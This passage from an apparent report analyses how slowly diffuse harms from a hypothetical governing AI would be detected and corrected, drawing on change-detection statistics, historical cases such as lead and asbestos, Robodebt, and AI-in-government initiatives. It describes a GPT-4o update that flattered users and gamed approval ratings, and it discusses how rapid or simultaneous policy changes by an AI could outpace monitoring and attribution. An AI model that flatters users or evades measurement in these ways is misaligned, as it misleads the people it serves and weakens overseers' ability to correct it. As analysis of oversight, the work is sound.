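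The formula can also underestimate how long detection takes, because it assumes that disturbances fade quickly. Vyushin, Fioletov and Shepherd (2007), in *Impact of long-range correlations on trend detection in total ozone*, found that some disturbances in the ozone layer fade much more slowly. Allowing for this moved the expected date for detecting the layer's recovery over northern middle and high latitudes from about 2030 to about 2045. Wages may behave similarly, since a recession can hold back people's earnings for years.

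### Detecting a sudden change

Some harms arrive all at once and then stay the same size. For example, an additive might raise hospital admissions within a month and keep them at the new level. The standard test for such a shift is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

CUSUM gives each new reading a score, which is positive if the reading fits "the harm has begun" better than "nothing has changed", and negative otherwise. A running total adds up the scores but never drops below zero, and the alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold. If analysts are looking for a rise of half a standard deviation, a month that is one standard deviation above normal adds 0.375 to the total, and a month exactly at normal subtracts 0.125. The total therefore stays close to zero most of the time before the harm begins, then climbs by an average of 0.125 a month.

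Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate the CUSUM test with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings, too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, the test detected the change 60 readings later, which was lucky, since a standard approximation puts the average delay at these settings at about 200. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but would also have set off a false alarm at reading 112.

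Better statistics can't remove this trade-off. Gary Lorden, a mathematician whose work Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) review in *Beyond boundaries*, proved in 1971 that when false alarms are very rare, even the best test has a worst-case average delay of about

log(1 / false-alarm rate) / information per reading

where log is the natural logarithm. The information per reading measures how strongly a typical reading after the change points to the change. For a shift in the average of normally distributed data, it equals half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. Halving the shift therefore leaves a quarter of the information and makes the delay four times as long.

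Making false alarms rarer delays true ones, because the threshold must be high enough that chance alone rarely reaches it, and a real harm then takes longer to reach it. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, simulated a shift of half a standard deviation and found the relationship that the theory predicts. From their result, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 18 readings to the delay, or a year and a half of monthly data. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the same formula adds 74 readings (six years), and for a tenth it adds 460 (38 years).

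The fourfold rule overstates the added delay when people tolerate more false alarms. If they accept an average of one per 1,000 readings, detection takes about 31 readings for a shift of half a standard deviation and 83 for a shift of a quarter, which is less than three times as long.

A governing AI would have good reason to want few false alarms, because each could lead it to withdraw a useful policy. But it would also be watching many indicators. If it tracked 1,000 and each gave a false alarm once every 1,000 months, it would get about one false alarm a month. Reducing false alarms to one every ten years would delay detection of a shift of half a standard deviation by about three years, and of a quarter of a standard deviation by nearly 13 years.

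Pooling the indicators can shorten this delay somewhat if one policy worsens many of them slightly. Halme and Koivunen compared six methods on 100 simulated streams of data. The methods designed to find a strong effect in a few streams worked best when the change was concentrated, but lost their advantage when it was more widespread. Another method improved as the number of affected streams grew, so it would suit a diffuse harm. Analysts who did not know what kind of harm to expect might have to run both types of method.

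### What faster action does to the loss

The following calculation is original to this report, and nobody has checked it against a real government. It combines the trend formula with the earlier rule that harm equals rate times delay.

Suppose the governing AI spreads the additive through the food supply eight times as fast, so that the damage builds up eight times as fast and the trend w is eight times as steep. Because n is proportional to w^(−2/3), analysts detect the trend in a quarter of the time. Damage has built up at eight times the rate for a quarter as long, so the loss at detection is only twice as large. In general, acting m times as fast multiplies the loss at detection by the cube root of m.

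This result doesn't depend on the details of one test. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) extended the theory of detection delay to changes that grow over time. In a steady decline, the information in each reading grows with the square of the distance the index has fallen, so the total after n years is proportional to w²n³. Detection requires a fixed total, so n is again proportional to w^(−2/3).

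Latency, such as the reading course's six years, does not shrink when the AI acts faster. If the AI teaches pupils eight times as fast, it causes eight times the loss before anyone can begin to measure it. The loss during a fixed response delay also grows eightfold. The table shows an invented case with a latency of six years, a response delay of one year, and a detection time of 12 years at normal speed. One unit of loss is the harm that a year of action causes at normal speed.

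| Part of the delay | Loss at normal speed | Loss at 8 times the speed | Loss at 64 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency: always 6 years | 6 | 48 | 384 |
| Detection delay: 12 years, 3 years, 9 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| Response delay: always 1 year | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| Total | 19 | 80 | 496 |

At normal speed, nearly two thirds of the loss builds up during the detection delay. At 64 times the speed, less than a tenth does, and latency accounts for more than three quarters. Speed is therefore most worrying for harms with a long latency, such as the reading course, and much less worrying for harms that begin to show at once, provided somebody is measuring the right thing and can respond quickly. Better statistics would help a slow government more than a fast one, because most of the fast government's loss comes before there is anything to detect.

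For sudden harms, faster action can even reduce the loss before detection. If it makes a shift eight times as large, Lorden's formula gives a delay 1/64 as long, so the loss falls to an eighth. The delay can't shrink indefinitely, since nobody can detect a harm before the next set of figures arrives. But a large, sudden harm may do less damage than a small one that goes unnoticed for decades.

This assumes that the AI uses its speed to make one change bigger. It could instead make eight different changes in the time one used to take. If each caused a small harm to a different aspect of life, each harm would take as long to detect as before, and the total loss would be eight times as large. If all eight harmed the same thing, analysts would detect the combined decline sooner, but they would not know which change to withdraw.

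### Why larger samples help only up to a point

A government can average out a lot of noise by collecting data on millions of people, but the loss from the reading course would still be hard to detect. The $500 that each pupil loses comes to $12.50 a year over a forty-year career. If young people's annual earnings have a standard deviation of $20,000, economists would need to compare about 56 million people who took the course with 56 million who did not. That would give them a 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss, the standard used in the trend formula.

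The three years allowed for detection in that example were therefore far too few. After three years, 300,000 former pupils would be at work. By comparing them with an equally large group, economists could reliably detect a loss only if it were at least about $170 a year, or nearly $7,000 over a career. With ten times as many pupils, they could detect a loss of about $54 a year, still more than four times the real loss, which might never show up in wage records.

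Researchers have run into this problem with real policies. Under the Affordable Care Act, some American states expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, while others did not. Bernard Black of Northwestern University and colleagues compared the two groups of states to study whether insurance prevents deaths. Their results for the first three years were compatible with either no effect or a large one. They concluded from simulations that even this nationwide experiment was too small to detect an effect of plausible size. *Health Insurance and Mortality* reached the same conclusion about a national study with records of every death.

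In *Saved by Medicaid* (2025), Wyse and Meyer linked census and tax records for 37 million low-income adults and compared states that expanded Medicaid at different times. They found that expansion reduced deaths in this group by 2.5 per cent. The estimated reduction among people who gained insurance was 21 per cent, but only about 12 in every 100 adults in the group gained it, which diluted the effect. In the population as a whole, the effect would have been smaller still. Wyse and Meyer were measuring a benefit and knew which people were likely to receive it, whereas analysts looking for an unknown harm would not know which group to examine.

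No sample is large enough to average out noise that everybody shares. Suppose each person's earnings vary by $20,000 because of individual luck, and the economy moves everyone's earnings up or down together by about $300. In the average for a million people, the individual part shrinks to $20, but the shared part is still $300, so a loss of $12.50 would be undetectable.

Weatherhead and colleagues note that adding monitoring stations saves time in detecting a trend only to the extent that their readings vary independently. If the noise in any two regions has a correlation of 0.25, averaging over any number of regions can at most halve the noise, which shortens the wait to detect a trend by no more than 37 per cent. A recession or an epidemic affects every region of a country at once, so a national government can't solve this problem by collecting data from more regions.

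### Finding the cause

Economists usually deal with shared noise, such as a recession, by comparing people who experienced a policy with similar people who did not. Both groups live through the recession, so subtracting one group's change in income from the other's removes the recession's effect. This method, called difference-in-differences, is also the main way to attribute a harm to a particular policy, but it stops working when the policy reaches everyone.

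*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) analyses policies that every region adopts, but at different times. Its simplest example has two regions and three years. Suppose region A adopts a new lending rule in the second year and region B in the third. In the second year, B is still unaffected, so its incomes show what would have happened in A without the rule. In the third year, both regions have the rule. If incomes then fall by 2 per cent in both, the cause could be the rule or a recession, and the data cannot show which.

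Borusyak and colleagues prove that if every region eventually adopts the policy, these comparisons can't measure the size of any effect that takes at least as long to appear as the gap between the first and last adoption. Economists can get round this only by making further assumptions, for example that the policy has the same effect everywhere.

If a governing AI introduced a reading course in every school within a week, comparing schools could reveal only effects that appeared within that week. To measure a loss that appears after six years, the AI would have to spread the rollout over more than six years or leave some schools out permanently. Better record-keeping would not help, because nobody can record what would have happened without the course.

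Careless analysis can make a slow harm look like a benefit. Until recently, economists often fitted a single average effect to data from policies that started at different times in different places. In the two-region example, that estimate equals A's effect in its first year, plus half of B's effect in its first year, minus half of A's effect in its second year. Suppose the lending rule costs each region 1 per cent of income in the first year, and costs A 5 per cent in the second. The estimate is then a gain of 1 per cent, because the method compares B with A, which the rule is already harming. Better methods avoid this mistake, and the difference can be large. Borusyak and colleagues re-analysed the effect of American tax rebates on spending and found it to be about half as large as earlier estimates.

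A governing AI would also make harms harder to measure by making many changes at once. If two changes always occur together, the data contain only their combined effect. If effects simply add up, analysts would need at least 1,000 independent comparisons between places or times with different combinations of changes to separate the effects of 1,000 changes. If some changes are harmful only in combination, the number of comparisons needed grows much faster with the number of changes.

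The American job market may be a current case of a harm that has been detected but not yet attributed to a cause. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. Employers had mostly hired fewer people rather than dismissing them, so few individuals could point to a job they had lost. The researchers suspect AI, but higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom could also explain part of the gap. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average, while in the broader economy it had hardly changed. This points towards AI, although the same industries may also have overhired during the pandemic.

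A comparison group can also disappear because people don't want to be in it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied whether AI tools make software developers faster. In its first experiment, in early 2025, developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. A second began in August 2025 with 57 developers, who submitted tasks that METR randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. By then, some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

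In the raw results, AI now appeared to save time, about 18 per cent for developers from the first experiment and 4 per cent for new recruits, but both estimates were also compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing from the data. It now regards the experiment as very weak evidence about the size of the effect.

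METR was trying to measure a benefit that appears within hours. Measuring a harm that takes years to appear would require a comparison group to go without the new policy for those years, while everyone else received any immediate benefits.

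## What do past slow harms and automated decisions show?

People have detected and corrected a few diffuse harms. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) thinned the ozone layer, leaded petrol damaged children's brains, and asbestos dust scarred lungs and caused cancer. Each harm went on for decades. The dates show that most of the delay was latency for ozone, detection delay for lead, and response delay for asbestos.

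### Three slow harms

From about 1950, companies used CFCs on a large scale in refrigerators and spray cans. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The chemists F. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned of this in 1974. According to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978 and the European Community adopted voluntary limits in 1979, before anyone had measured any damage. In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a steep loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting these chemicals, in 1987, and rich countries had nearly stopped making CFCs by 1996.

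American satellites had been measuring ozone since the late 1970s, but British scientists using instruments on the ground were the first to publish evidence of its decline. The satellite software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, as suspect. No observation before 1983 had been below 200, according to RealClimate, a website run by climate scientists. When NASA's scientists reprocessed the data without the flag, the decline was clear. A governing AI would also have to clean its data automatically, and the first signs of an unprecedented harm might look like faulty readings.

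Leaded petrol, which contained a lead compound to stop engines from knocking, went on sale in Ohio in 1923. Several workers died making the compound the next year. Those deaths were obvious, but in 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning from exhaust fumes would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed the harm. In 1926 a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban.

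By the mid-1930s about nine tenths of American petrol contained lead, so there was almost no unexposed group left for comparison. Robert Kehoe, the industry's leading scientist, argued that some lead in the body was natural. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that a typical American carried about 100 times the natural amount. In 1979 Herbert Needleman, who later co-wrote the lead chapter in volume 2 of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, measured the harm to ordinary children with his colleagues, using milk teeth as a record of past exposure. Children with the most lead in their teeth scored about 4.5 IQ points lower than those with the least, a difference too small for a parent to notice in one child.

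Asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. As Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos*, a chapter in the Agency's first volume, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported injured lungs among asbestos workers in 1898. A year later a London doctor saw a 33-year-old man who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom, but nobody checked what had happened to the other nine. The doctor told a government inquiry in 1906 that employers now took more care over dust, and the inquiry did not include asbestos-related illness in its list of industrial diseases.

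A proper survey of 363 asbestos workers in 1930 found the lung disease asbestosis in 66 per cent of those with at least 20 years in the job, and in none with less than four. This was probably an underestimate, because the survey missed everyone who had left through ill health. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. It banned all asbestos in 1999.

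| | CFCs and ozone | Leaded petrol in the US | Asbestosis in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale use begins | about 1950 | 1923 | 1879 |
| First clear warning | 1974 | 1925 | 1898 |
| Harm first appears | about 1980 | about 1930 | by 1898 |
| Accepted evidence of harm | 1985 | 1979 | 1930 |
| Effective action | 1996 | 1986 | 1999 |
| **Latency** | 30 years | 7 years | up to 19 years |
| **Detection delay** | 5 years | 49 years | 32 years |
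| **Response delay** | 11 years | 7 years | 69 years |
| **Total delay** | 46 years | 63 years | 120 years |
| Expected recovery | 2040 to 2066 | after the exposed generations have died | after the exposed workers have died |

Splitting each delay into parts involves some judgement. "Effective action" means the point at which rules had stopped most new emissions or exposure. The year lead first harmed children is a rough guess, since nobody was looking for it. If the weak regulations of 1931 counted as effective, the response to asbestosis would have taken one year instead of 69, and detection would have been the longest part of the delay.

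The seven-year figure for lead also makes the response look more deliberate than it was. The American government began to limit lead in petrol in 1973, before Needleman's study. Lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers began fitting in 1975, so new cars needed unleaded petrol regardless of what people believed about lead's effects on children. The limit that removed most of the remaining lead took effect in 1986.

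A governing AI might have shortened these delays by very different amounts. It could have enforced the asbestos rules from 1931. With lead, faster analysis alone would have achieved little, because for decades nobody collected data that could reveal the harm to ordinary children. With CFCs, most of the delay passed before there was an ozone hole to detect.

### What remains after the correction

Stopping emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals did not remove those already in the atmosphere. Their concentrations over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their levels before the ozone hole appeared. According to the official 2022 assessment, cited in the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic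 and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue.

Lead levels in people's blood fell much faster than CFC levels in the air. Between 1976 and 1980, average blood lead in the United States fell by 37 per cent as lead in petrol declined, but the damage to the brain lasts. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, or about 2.6 each. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

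Asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. The disease appears on average about 40 years after first exposure. Most experts accepted the link by 1964, but Britain took another 35 years to impose a full ban. British deaths from mesothelioma were expected to peak 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did, and the disease still kills more than 2,000 people a year there.

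The Dutch ministry responsible for health and social security expected 52,600 asbestos victims between 1969 and 2030. Gee and Greenberg cite a calculation, made for Greenpeace, that a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of them. On those figures, the 28-year delay after the evidence was available accounted for nearly two thirds of the victims, and the rest would have fallen ill even with the earlier ban.

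Gee and Greenberg also describe a trap they call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to develop, so evidence about them always concerns dust levels from decades earlier. Each time new evidence appeared, employers could reply that factories were cleaner now and that nobody had shown the new levels to be harmful. Nobody could test this for another 20 to 40 years, by which time conditions had changed again.

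A governing AI that revised its policies every week could unintentionally create the same problem. Any evidence of slow harm would concern an old version of a policy that the AI had since revised hundreds of times. The AI could truthfully say that nobody had shown the current version to be harmful, but the harm would continue if every version shared the same fault.

### Were these cases chosen because they went badly?

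Asbestos and lead are famous because people responded so late. Someone who looked only at such cases would conclude that warnings are usually right and governments usually slow. The first *Late lessons* volume's editors were aware of this problem and asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable.

For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts to find claims that a government had regulated a risk that did not exist (*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, 2013). They found 88 cases and compared each with scientific reviews. About a third were real risks, including acid rain. In another third, such as the long-term effects of mobile phones, the science was unsettled. In most of the rest, no government had acted on the alarm, the critics had considered only part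 of the risk, or one danger had to be weighed against another.

Only four cases met the definition of a false alarm. American officials labelled the sweetener saccharin as a possible cause of cancer, planted extra maize against a blight that did not return, hesitated to allow irradiated food, and in 1976 began vaccinating the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

The figures don't establish Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. A case counted as a false alarm only if later evidence gave "high confidence" of no harm. Scientists might need decades to rule out a diffuse harm with that much confidence, so some of the undecided third could be unrecognised false alarms. If all the undecided cases were false alarms, there would be roughly as many false alarms as real risks.

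A few authors, mostly critics of regulation, supplied most of the 88 cases. Four out of 88 is therefore the share of their complaints that held up when checked, and the share of all precautionary rules that prove unnecessary could be higher or lower. The definition also excludes scares that did damage without leading to any regulation. Parents' fears about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced vaccination in Britain, but the case doesn't count because health agencies never restricted the vaccine.

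The swine flu programme shows that responding to a false alarm can do harm. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died, from a strain that resembled the flu of 1918. The government set aside $135 million for vaccine and inoculated 40 million people, and the programme caused some deaths. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. Others thought that distribution would take too long if the flu did return. Waiting would have been much safer if the government could have vaccinated people in days. A governing AI's speed could help in such a case, because an authority that can respond quickly has less need to act before it is sure.

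The records also omit harms that nobody detected. Historians can study the harm from asbestos because scientists eventually found it, so even a complete list of known cases would probably understate how long diffuse harms can last. This bias is in the opposite direction from the first, and nobody knows which is larger.

Ozone is a useful check because the correction is working. Governments restricted some uses of ozone-depleting chemicals before they had measured any damage, and agreed a treaty two years after scientists discovered the hole. In a summary of the second volume, PreventionWeb counts five of the volume's stories as showing the benefits of a quick response, so success is uncommon in the series but not unique to ozone.

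Even so, the success is hard to see from one year to the next. In *Detecting the recovery of total column ozone* (2000), Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues applied the trend-detection method described earlier and expected that detecting recovery would take between 15 and 45 years in most regions. Detection is slow because ozone loss varies so much from year to year. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), the American agency for oceans and the atmosphere. The difference was mainly due to the weather, as an unusually strong ring of winds trapped cold air over the pole. Without the fall in ozone-destroying chemicals since 2000, the 2026 hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger.

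The treaty also contained a mistake that took decades to surface. It exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that production would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the typical figure at 3.6 per cent and found that production has been rising. If nothing changes, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years. A successful correction can therefore need monitoring long after the original problem seems solved, because it can contain errors that take years to show.

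### Automated decisions about welfare

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed people within weeks, and they complained almost at once, but the government took about three years to stop it. The scheme, which began in 2015 and expanded nationally in September 2016, looked for people who had received too much in benefits. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months without a job, the averaging would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight. She would appear to have been working while on benefits, and the system would send her a demand for repayment.

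Before automation, officials opened about 20,000 such cases a year. By the end of 2016, the system was sending about 20,000 letters a week. The person who received a letter had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had doubted the legality of averaging as early as 2014. Newspapers were reporting many complaints by January 2017. In March 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. It stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, shortly before conceding a case in the Federal Court, and announced refunds in May 2020.

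The Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful demands at A$1.76 billion or more, made against about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The response delay was 32 months from the tribunal's first ruling, far longer than the latency and detection delay combined. The Commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, when he examined the scheme in 2017. A governing AI that was honest and ready to withdraw a faulty policy would have avoided much of this delay. Robodebt is therefore weak evidence that slow measurement is a problem, and stronger evidence that early detection achieves little if the people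 in charge resist correction.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority demanded that thousands of parents repay their childcare benefits in full, often tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as a missing signature. In August 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of 232 families and called for compensation. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the authorities have since recognised more than 40,000.

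The affair included a second harm that was much harder to see. The tax authority used a computer model to choose which applications its staff should check, and for a time the model counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk. No parent could know that the model had made an investigation more likely. The Dutch Data Protection Authority established this in 2020 by investigating the system itself. Individual complaints exposed the unfair bills in this case because parents knew when they had received one, but complaints could not have exposed a small bias spread over many applicants.

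Software caused only part of the damage. The harsh repayment rule came from the law and its interpretation, and officials made many of the decisions. Robodebt used a short, fixed formula. Both cases show that automation can multiply decisions without a matching increase in the capacity to hear appeals, but they don't show how a more capable AI would judge a claim.

### A fault that took days to correct

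OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update flattered users and endorsed bad ideas so readily that people began posting examples online. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April and finished in about a day, roughly four days after the release.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explains how the fault got past OpenAI's checks. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited flattery. The new version did well on standard tests, and a trial with a small group of users suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the test and trial results were good.

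This resembles the reading course, with approval ratings in place of test scores. A small change in what the system optimized for improved the ratings being tracked but harmed something nobody had measured. OpenAI could correct the problem quickly because the effect was large enough to see in a single conversation, the company controlled every copy of the model, and it had kept the previous version.

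A milder version of the fault lasted much longer. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers higher and trusted the model more, so user ratings would have misled designers.

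Withdrawing a model also became harder as people grew attached to it. In April 2025, OpenAI took a day to go back to an earlier version, when the update was three days old. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users protested that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. It did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026. Entrenchment can evidently begin within months, even when no law or institution depends on the system.

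### Measuring the gradual effects of AI

Researchers have begun to look for slower effects. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, such as the model confirming a conspiracy theory, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. Severe risks of distorted values and distorted actions were rarer, at about one in 2,100 and one in 6,000 respectively.

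These rates are small, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 77,000 of the first kind. The share of conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and users tended to rate such conversations more highly than others. Users gave lower ratings when they seemed to have acted on distorted values or done something they regretted, but those who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still rated the conversations well.

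Sharma and colleagues are studying in individual conversations what the theory of gradual disempowerment describes for whole societies, but the link between the two remains unproven. An AI system classified the conversations by their potential for harm, and nobody tracked what happened to the users afterward. The rise over time could reflect a change in who uses Claude or in what they discuss. The study shows that a company can monitor a rare problem across millions of conversations while it is happening, whereas nobody monitored the harm from lead as it happened.

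Doctors may lose skill after they start using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI to help find growths with the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. This was probably because doctors had come to rely on the AI, but the study was not a randomised trial, and changes in patients or workload could account for part of the drop.

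If the loss of skill is real, it took only months to show up in 1,443 examinations, because hospitals already recorded the relevant outcome and doctors still did some examinations without AI. A hospital that used AI for every patient could not measure how well its doctors performed without it. Its detection rate could improve while its doctors' own ability declined, and it would discover the loss only when the AI failed.

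### Governments that use AI to write or apply rules

No system described so far combined authority with the ability to revise its own decisions quickly. Robodebt's demands carried the force of the state, but the formula behind them stayed the same for years. ChatGPT can't bind anyone, although OpenAI can change it overnight. These cases therefore don't show how long a governing AI would take to correct a diffuse harm, or whether it would correct one at all. Some governments are now moving toward combining authority with quick revision, although officials still approve the results.

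In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to help write and amend laws with AI. The system is meant to link laws to court rulings and public services, track the laws' effects and suggest changes. The government expects it to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system, Diella, as minister for public procurement and promised to gradually hand it decisions on public contracts.

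ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials hoped to cut the time from idea to complete draft to 30 days. According to meeting notes, the department's chief lawyer said it wanted "good enough" rules and did not need perfect or even very good ones.

The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, an American cost-cutting body, had built a tool to find federal rules to abolish. Its planners hoped to remove about half of some 200,000. At the housing department, the tool had produced decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks, and an employee said it had misread the law several times. Lawyers can catch a misreading by comparing the tool's output with the text. But if several of those sections had each protected tenants' health a little and were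 removed together, statisticians would see a slow decline in health with hundreds of possible causes.

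## When does a late correction come too late?

Some damage heals slowly once its cause stops, some can be repaired at a price, and some is permanent. The ozone layer is healing now that factories make hardly any CFCs. Asbestos stays in old buildings until somebody pays to remove it. Nobody can bring back the people asbestos has killed or restore the IQ points that children lost to lead.

Multiplying the rate of harm by the total delay gives the damage done, but not how much of it will last. If 10 per cent of the remaining damage heals each year, the amount outstanding never exceeds ten years' worth of harm, however late the correction comes. Permanent damage keeps growing until the harm is corrected. Damage that would have healed can also become permanent as it builds up, so a correction that works in year fifteen may fail in year sixteen.

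In *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999) sorted polluted lakes in a similar way. Some clear as soon as less phosphorus flows in. Others clear only after people cut the inflow to very low levels for a time, and some stay murky however far people cut it.

### A lake that stays murky

Phosphorus from farms and sewage feeds algae, which cloud the water. The mud at the bottom also stores phosphorus, and releases much more of it once the lake is already rich in it. *Skill (or lack thereof) of data-model fusion techniques* sets out a standard model of this process. In one version, the level of phosphorus changes from year to year as follows:

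next year's x = x − b x + x² / (1 + x²) + a

Here x is the phosphorus in the water, a is the amount people add each year, and b is the share the lake loses each year. The fraction is the phosphorus that comes back out of the mud. It is close to zero in a clean lake, rises steeply as the lake gets dirtier, and then levels off. With b = 0.52, the lake settles at these levels:

| Phosphorus added each year | Final level if the lake starts clear | Final level if the lake starts murky |
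|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.25 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 1.42 |
| 0.08 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

If farmers slowly add more phosphorus to a clear lake, little seems to happen until the yearly amount passes 0.074. The level in the water then climbs from about 0.3 to more than 1.4. This threshold is a tipping point, beyond which the lake moves to a new state without any further increase in the yearly amount. Cutting that amount back to 0.07, or even 0.04, doesn't clear the water, because the mud now releases phosphorus into it. The lake clears only if farmers add less than 0.020 a year. This dependence on the lake's history is called hysteresis.

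A murky lake that loses less than half its phosphorus a year (b below 0.5) stays murky even when people add nothing. Cutting pollution alone can therefore repair a lake that loses 52 per cent a year, but not one that loses 49 per cent. While they are clear, the two lakes look almost the same, with phosphorus levels of 0.09 and 0.10 when 0.04 is added each year. A governing AI could have excellent data on a healthy system and still be unsure whether a mistake would be reversible.

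Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands behaved much like the model. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) covers three decades of its history. The lake lost its clear water and underwater plants in the late 1960s, when phosphorus rose above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and did not regain them until phosphorus fell below 0.10. In 1979 the authorities cut phosphorus inflow by about two thirds. Algae declined promptly, but the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding bream kept stirring up the mud. Fishing crews began removing bream in large numbers in 1993, and the whole lake was clear from 1996, 17 years after the main correction.

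Lake Veluwe's recovery needed a second measure unrelated to the original cause. Ibelings and colleagues identified an intermediate stage, with clear water over the plants and murky water elsewhere, so a real lake can have more than the two states in the model. They caution that field data alone can't formally prove what caused each shift.

Some lakes may take far longer to recover, perhaps a thousand years, so no one alive today would see it happen. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium*, the ecologist Stephen Carpenter warns that over-fertilised soil will keep feeding phosphorus into lakes unless people change how they manage the soil.

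Hysteresis also changes how close to a threshold a manager can sensibly operate. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) models a harvested resource, such as fish, that breeds poorly once its stock falls too low and recovers only when the stock climbs to a higher level. A manager can hold the stock exactly at the tipping point if there is no hysteresis, but hysteresis makes that position unstable. An AI that pushed every policy to the limit set by its model would take this risk in many places at once.

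Nobody has measured such a threshold for a whole society. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk depends on one but leaves its value to later work.

### Crossing a threshold and coming back

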